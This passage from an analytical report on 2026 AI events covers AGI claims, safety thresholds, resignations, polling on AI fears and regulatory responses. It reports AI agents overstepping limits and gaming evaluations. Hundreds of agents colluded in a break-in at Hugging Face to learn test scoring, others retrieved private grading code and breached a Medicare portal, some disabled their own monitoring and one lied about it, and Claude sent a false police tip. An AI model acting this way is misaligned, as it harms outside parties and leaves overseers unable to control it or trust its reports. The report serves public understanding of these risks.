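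The evidence about investors is better. When American markets reopened after a long weekend, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Investors seem to have been betting more that OpenAI had overtaken its rivals than that the economy was about to change completely.

Halperin thinks real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better measure than share prices. People who expect much faster growth expect to be richer later, so they have less reason to save now, and borrowers have to offer higher rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates, so investors who expected AI to bring 10% growth should push them to about 10%. Rates were far below that, and Astra hardly moved them. He also cites a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that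 long-term government bond yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases.

Investors therefore don't seem to have treated the announcement as news of an economic transformation, though they may still have thought AI was dangerous. Some might expect a catastrophe without expecting growth first, as Yudkowsky does, and it isn't clear how they would bet on it.

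Repeated claims of AGI might still make it harder to raise an alarm later. Huang was celebrating, so a false claim from him doesn't damage the credibility of people who warn about AI as a false alarm would, but it may make people take the term less seriously. Someone who has heard several times that AGI is here, and seen life go on as before, has less reason to react when a more careful person says it. No study seems to have measured this effect.

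### What a claim worth alarm would look like

To justify alarm, a claim would need to rest on a criterion set before anyone saw the result. A system that meets the criterion should be able to do something consequential. People outside the company should check the result, and those with the power to respond should already have agreed how they would do so. Each of the best-known claims and tests of 2026 fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

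| | Fixed beforehand | Linked to a danger | Outside check | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's "AGI has arrived" | No | No | No | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Yes | No | Yes, by judges | Only a donation |
| OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity threshold | Yes | Yes | OpenAI made the decision itself | Yes, by OpenAI |

The last row comes from the same model launch. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classed as "critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. According to Axios, this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This claim is much more specific than Huang's, and it is alarming whether or not Astra is AGI.

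Because of the classification, OpenAI slowed the release to run more safety tests and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman told Stratechery that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and had used Astra to look for weaknesses in them. OpenAI still planned to offer the model to paying ChatGPT customers within days and to loosen some of its safeguards within weeks. It also released Astra despite finding that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, a decline the company called serious.

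Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have thresholds, and the three companies have handled uncertainty differently. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't shown that the model had crossed its threshold. Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each of its critical levels. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks in 2025, the company said it would test more often and speed up its safeguards. OpenAI began responding to Astra before it had finished testing, when it judged that the model could reach the critical level.

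It can make sense to act on a possibility, as with tornado warnings. But all three cases share a weakness: the company decides both whether its model has crossed the threshold and what to do about it. METR disagreed with Anthropic over the threshold for automated research, which shows that outsiders with access can reach a different conclusion.

Automated research is also the milestone on Toner's list that most needs a clear criterion. Latent Space reports that Pachocki called Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. That could matter more than a claim that AGI has arrived, but an intern's work can range from tidying data to contributing major research ideas. A company could instead commit in advance to a specific test. For example, it could agree to stop using a model for research if outside evaluators find that the model, working alone for a month, improves a training method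 as much as a typical team of five researchers would. The company would not resume that use until the evaluators had approved its controls. People could still argue about the details of the test, but they would have to do so before knowing which answer suited them.

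## The incidents and resignations of 2026 and what the public made of them

While OpenAI and Nvidia were celebrating the arrival of AGI, the public learned that AI agents had attacked other organisations' computers and that some of the people building these systems were frightened of them. Opinion polls from before and after give some idea of how much the news changed people's minds.

### The July break-in and the later disclosures

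In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

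OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but people can disagree about what it showed. Someone who fears an AI takeover can point out that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack their developer hadn't authorised. Someone less worried can answer that the agents were only optimising for a good score and that OpenAI needed better containment.

More cases came out in the autumn, many of them older than the break-in. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the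 incident "completely unacceptable".

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that the company thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

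Anthropic had similar problems. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and other reports, the incident took two months to come to light. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

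These delays make public opinion harder to interpret, because people can react to an incident only after it is disclosed. Several months of incidents disclosed within a few weeks can also look like a sudden deterioration.

### Coxon's resignation and the week that followed

Jacob Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay on a commentary blog, quotes him accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

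By the next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had publicly agreed that the danger was real. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). These views are compatible because his estimate is mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

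Because Hubinger gave a probability, an uneventful decade would do little harm to his credibility. Coxon took a bigger risk by naming much earlier dates, even though he presented them only as possibilities. In a BBC interview that Saturday, he said the worst case was two years away, or six months to a year in one scenario involving swarms of agents.

Other people in the industry soon spoke up. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies should deliberately pace their progress, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk each endorsed the idea. This looks like the process Grace described, in which each speaker makes it easier for the next to speak. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but in September they went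 further by supporting a slower pace.

Researchers had resigned over safety before without attracting much notice. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks the Hugging Face break-in and mathematical results such as the Navier–Stokes proof had made the public easier to alarm by September. It also helped that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and that Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon had also asked safety campaigners to spread the news, but thinks nobody expected it to spread so far.

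Lambert himself does not believe the warnings. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes disasters such as attacks on infrastructure seriously. He also thinks many employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with the outside world. If he is right, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have picked up their views from the same colleagues.

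By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

### What people told pollsters

Pollsters soon asked the public about these events. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, which the firm Public First ran online with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) gives more results from the same poll. Quinnipiac University published its poll two weeks later. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a survey by the Associated Press and the research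 centre NORC.

| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, "moderate" 26%, very small or none 22% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
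| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | The speed of AI development | "Too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in mid-September, likewise found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted development to slow down but not stop.

Support for stopping depends heavily on the choices people are given. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% preferred to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options; 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen to slow down if they had been given that option.

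The public was more united on regulation. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation. However, respondents gave up nothing by telling a pollster this, and the question didn't mention a specific drawback, such as losing a lead to China.

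About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. An employee who resigns should be easier to believe than an executive. If, for example, 60% of executives who feared extinction said so, and 30% of those who only wanted publicity said the same, a warning would double the odds that an executive was sincere. If 5% of frightened employees gave up their jobs to warn the public, but only 0.5% of other employees did, a resignation would raise the odds of sincerity tenfold. Sincere employees could still be wrong about the danger, but the public couldn't fairly dismiss their warnings as marketing.

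### Whether concern had risen

Americans were already worried a year earlier. In October 2025 YouGov, a polling company, asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles compares this with the 63% in the Politico poll who saw at least a moderate risk, and concludes that belief "rose on cue".

The two figures aren't comparable. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might reasonably call that a moderate risk, but wouldn't call extinction somewhat likely. If only "almost certain" and "significant" count as matching the earlier answers, the share fell from 53% to 37%. The wording affects the comparison far more than sampling error, which is only about three points on the difference.

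Another YouGov survey shows how unreliable such comparisons are. In *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from before the incidents, 41% were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race. That is a smaller share than thought AI alone was likely to destroy humanity, which makes little sense. The wording and the surrounding questions probably explain much of the difference.

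Surveys that repeat the same question are a better guide, but Our World in Data, a research site, notes that long-run comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare. In the best-known series, the Pew Research Center asks Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about AI. The share who are more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, and was 52% again in mid-2026, although SmarterArticles describes a steady rise over the whole period. On this measure, the big change came three years before Coxon resigned. People under 30 are an exception, since a majority of them (55%) were more concerned for the first time in 2026. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) reported Pew's new results on 21 August.

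Only Quinnipiac's figures allow a direct comparison of the months before and after the incidents. In its September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But someone who had just begun to fear extinction might still answer a question about daily life the same way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, suggests that broader worries grew.

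Many people in Britain were also worried before the incidents. In a December YouGov survey of 1,287 adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Quinnipiac found 73% on a similar question in America after the incidents. On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, YouGov used its daily question to ask Britons about a more extreme possibility, whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, YouGov's report on that week's warnings, describes concern as growing.

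Australian polls that repeated the same questions over time also show that concern was growing before September 2026. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% saw a risk of human extinction from AI within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), the share who thought the risks to society outweighed the benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64%.

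### A growing political divide

The national averages don't show that concern has risen among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. If three in ten Americans are liberals, the change among them alone would raise the national figure by about six points.

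An earlier study by Clearer Thinking, a group that builds tools for better reasoning, had found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern about AI, but the link was clear by the autumn. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

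President Trump may have widened the gap between liberals and conservatives. Asked on 11 September whether he worried about extinction, he said he did not and that the danger was failing to "win AI". He later called the fears a hoax. But the gap seems to have opened before these remarks, and it is narrower on the risk of extinction. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

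### Concern and attention are different

A poll about concern measures what people say when someone raises the subject, not how often they think about it. Suppose 60% of people said they were worried about AI in both August and September, but the share who brought it up themselves rose from 2% to 20%. The poll would show no change, while a politician reading letters from voters would notice a tenfold increase.

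Attention clearly rose in September. News organisations that rarely cover arguments among AI researchers reported Coxon and Hubinger's statements, and Vox ran an article titled "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". Within a month, many pollsters also chose to ask about human survival, so the apparent rise in fear may partly reflect new questions about a fear people already had.

Public concern about AI started low. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked about important issues facing the country in June 2026, the most common answers were the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%) (ONS, 2026). Gallup's March survey of Americans' worries covered 16 subjects, none of them AI, according to SmarterArticles. The omission shows what Gallup thought worth asking about, but not how many people would have chosen AI if it had been listed.

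SmarterArticles argues that the September warnings changed beliefs but not behaviour. Its main evidence is that only about 300 people joined a London march that organisers called the largest AI safety protest so far. But the march took place on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people responded to him. The essay appeared five weeks after the resignation, which is very little time to build a political movement.

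YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons still used AI every week. That doesn't necessarily conflict with being worried about it. Someone can think future systems could be catastrophic and still use current ones to draft emails, because one person's refusal would barely reduce the risk. Voting, donating or writing to politicians because of AI would be a better sign of conviction.

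Public opinion can matter suddenly after years of having little effect. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, its director of political data gave the example of the Supreme Court overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls showed beforehand that overturning it was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. His colleague worried that it might take a crisis for public opinion about AI to have a similar effect.

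### Why polls can't identify the cause

Too many events came close together for a poll to show which of them worried people. Brockman and Huang made their AGI claims on 3 and 6 September. The Navier–Stokes result and Coxon's resignation both came on the 8th, Hubinger's estimate was out by the 9th, and Amodei's essay appeared on the 12th. Politico's pollsters began work the next day. Anyone who had followed the news had heard about several of these events, and people who hadn't followed it differed from those who had in many other ways.

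The causes also depended on each other. The break-in made Coxon's warning more believable, if Lambert is right, and the warning gave journalists a reason to return to the break-in. The question of how much concern each one caused may therefore have no single answer. If neither would have had much effect alone, removing either would have removed nearly all of the increase in concern.

A weekly survey that repeated one question from June to October would have helped identify the cause. If concern had risen once the break-in became public and then levelled off, the incident would be the likelier cause. If concern had stayed flat until the second week of September and then risen, the insiders' warnings would be the likelier cause, though the AGI claims would still be hard to rule out. Researchers can separate the causes more cleanly with an experiment in which some people read only about the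 break-in, some only about the resignation, some about both and some about neither.

### Experiments on warnings about extinction

Similar experiments have tested the worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI causing a catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

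The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about the same as one reader in four moving up by a point. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, which could not be distinguished from chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

The experiments showed no consistent sign that catastrophe headlines distracted readers from present harms. The strongest evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where readers of those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants in every group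 still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, says the findings refute the distraction argument. That seems right for individual opinions, because people can raise their rating of one danger without lowering another. It is less clear for newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, so their results can't show whether a month of extinction stories would leave a parliament with less time for a bill on bias.

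The public's priorities looked similar after the September warnings. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents doing harm.

Hearing a live argument may affect people more than headlines do, at least if they are newcomers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

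Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median only had to move from one range to the next. The average rose by about six points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

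This is much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group. One of the researchers was the speaker, so some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Still, the pattern is plausible, because people who have already heard the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again. That would help explain why opinion changed little on questions that people had been answering for years.

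Neither study followed up weeks later or tested news of a real incident. A report that AI has broken into a company's computers could affect people quite differently from a headline about what AI might do.

### What companies and governments did

Some of the responses followed directly from incidents. On 18 August, after the break-in but three weeks before Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. The second pause came at the height of public concern, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) attributes it to a research model having gained limited internet access. The company resumed training without live internet access and added a central system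 that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The decision was consistent with his September essay, so the public debate may have influenced it, but he had also been warning about these risks for years.

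*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and its rivals haven't stopped.

California's lawsuit is the clearest case of a government responding to an event. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). Unlike an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, however widely believed, a break-in gives a court a victim, a date and a company to hold responsible.

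Work on the bill to ban superintelligence began before the September warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, and formally unveiled it on the 23rd. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and impose penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. The resignation probably explains some of the attention the bill received, but it can't explain why they wrote it. The bill has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

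In Europe, regulators could respond to the new incidents under a law agreed long before the break-in. Since 2 August, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Without the companies' disclosures, the Commission would have had much less to investigate. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research.

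The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is harder to classify because it started before the September warnings, though the incidents may have given it a new focus. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had begun the inquiry during the summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.
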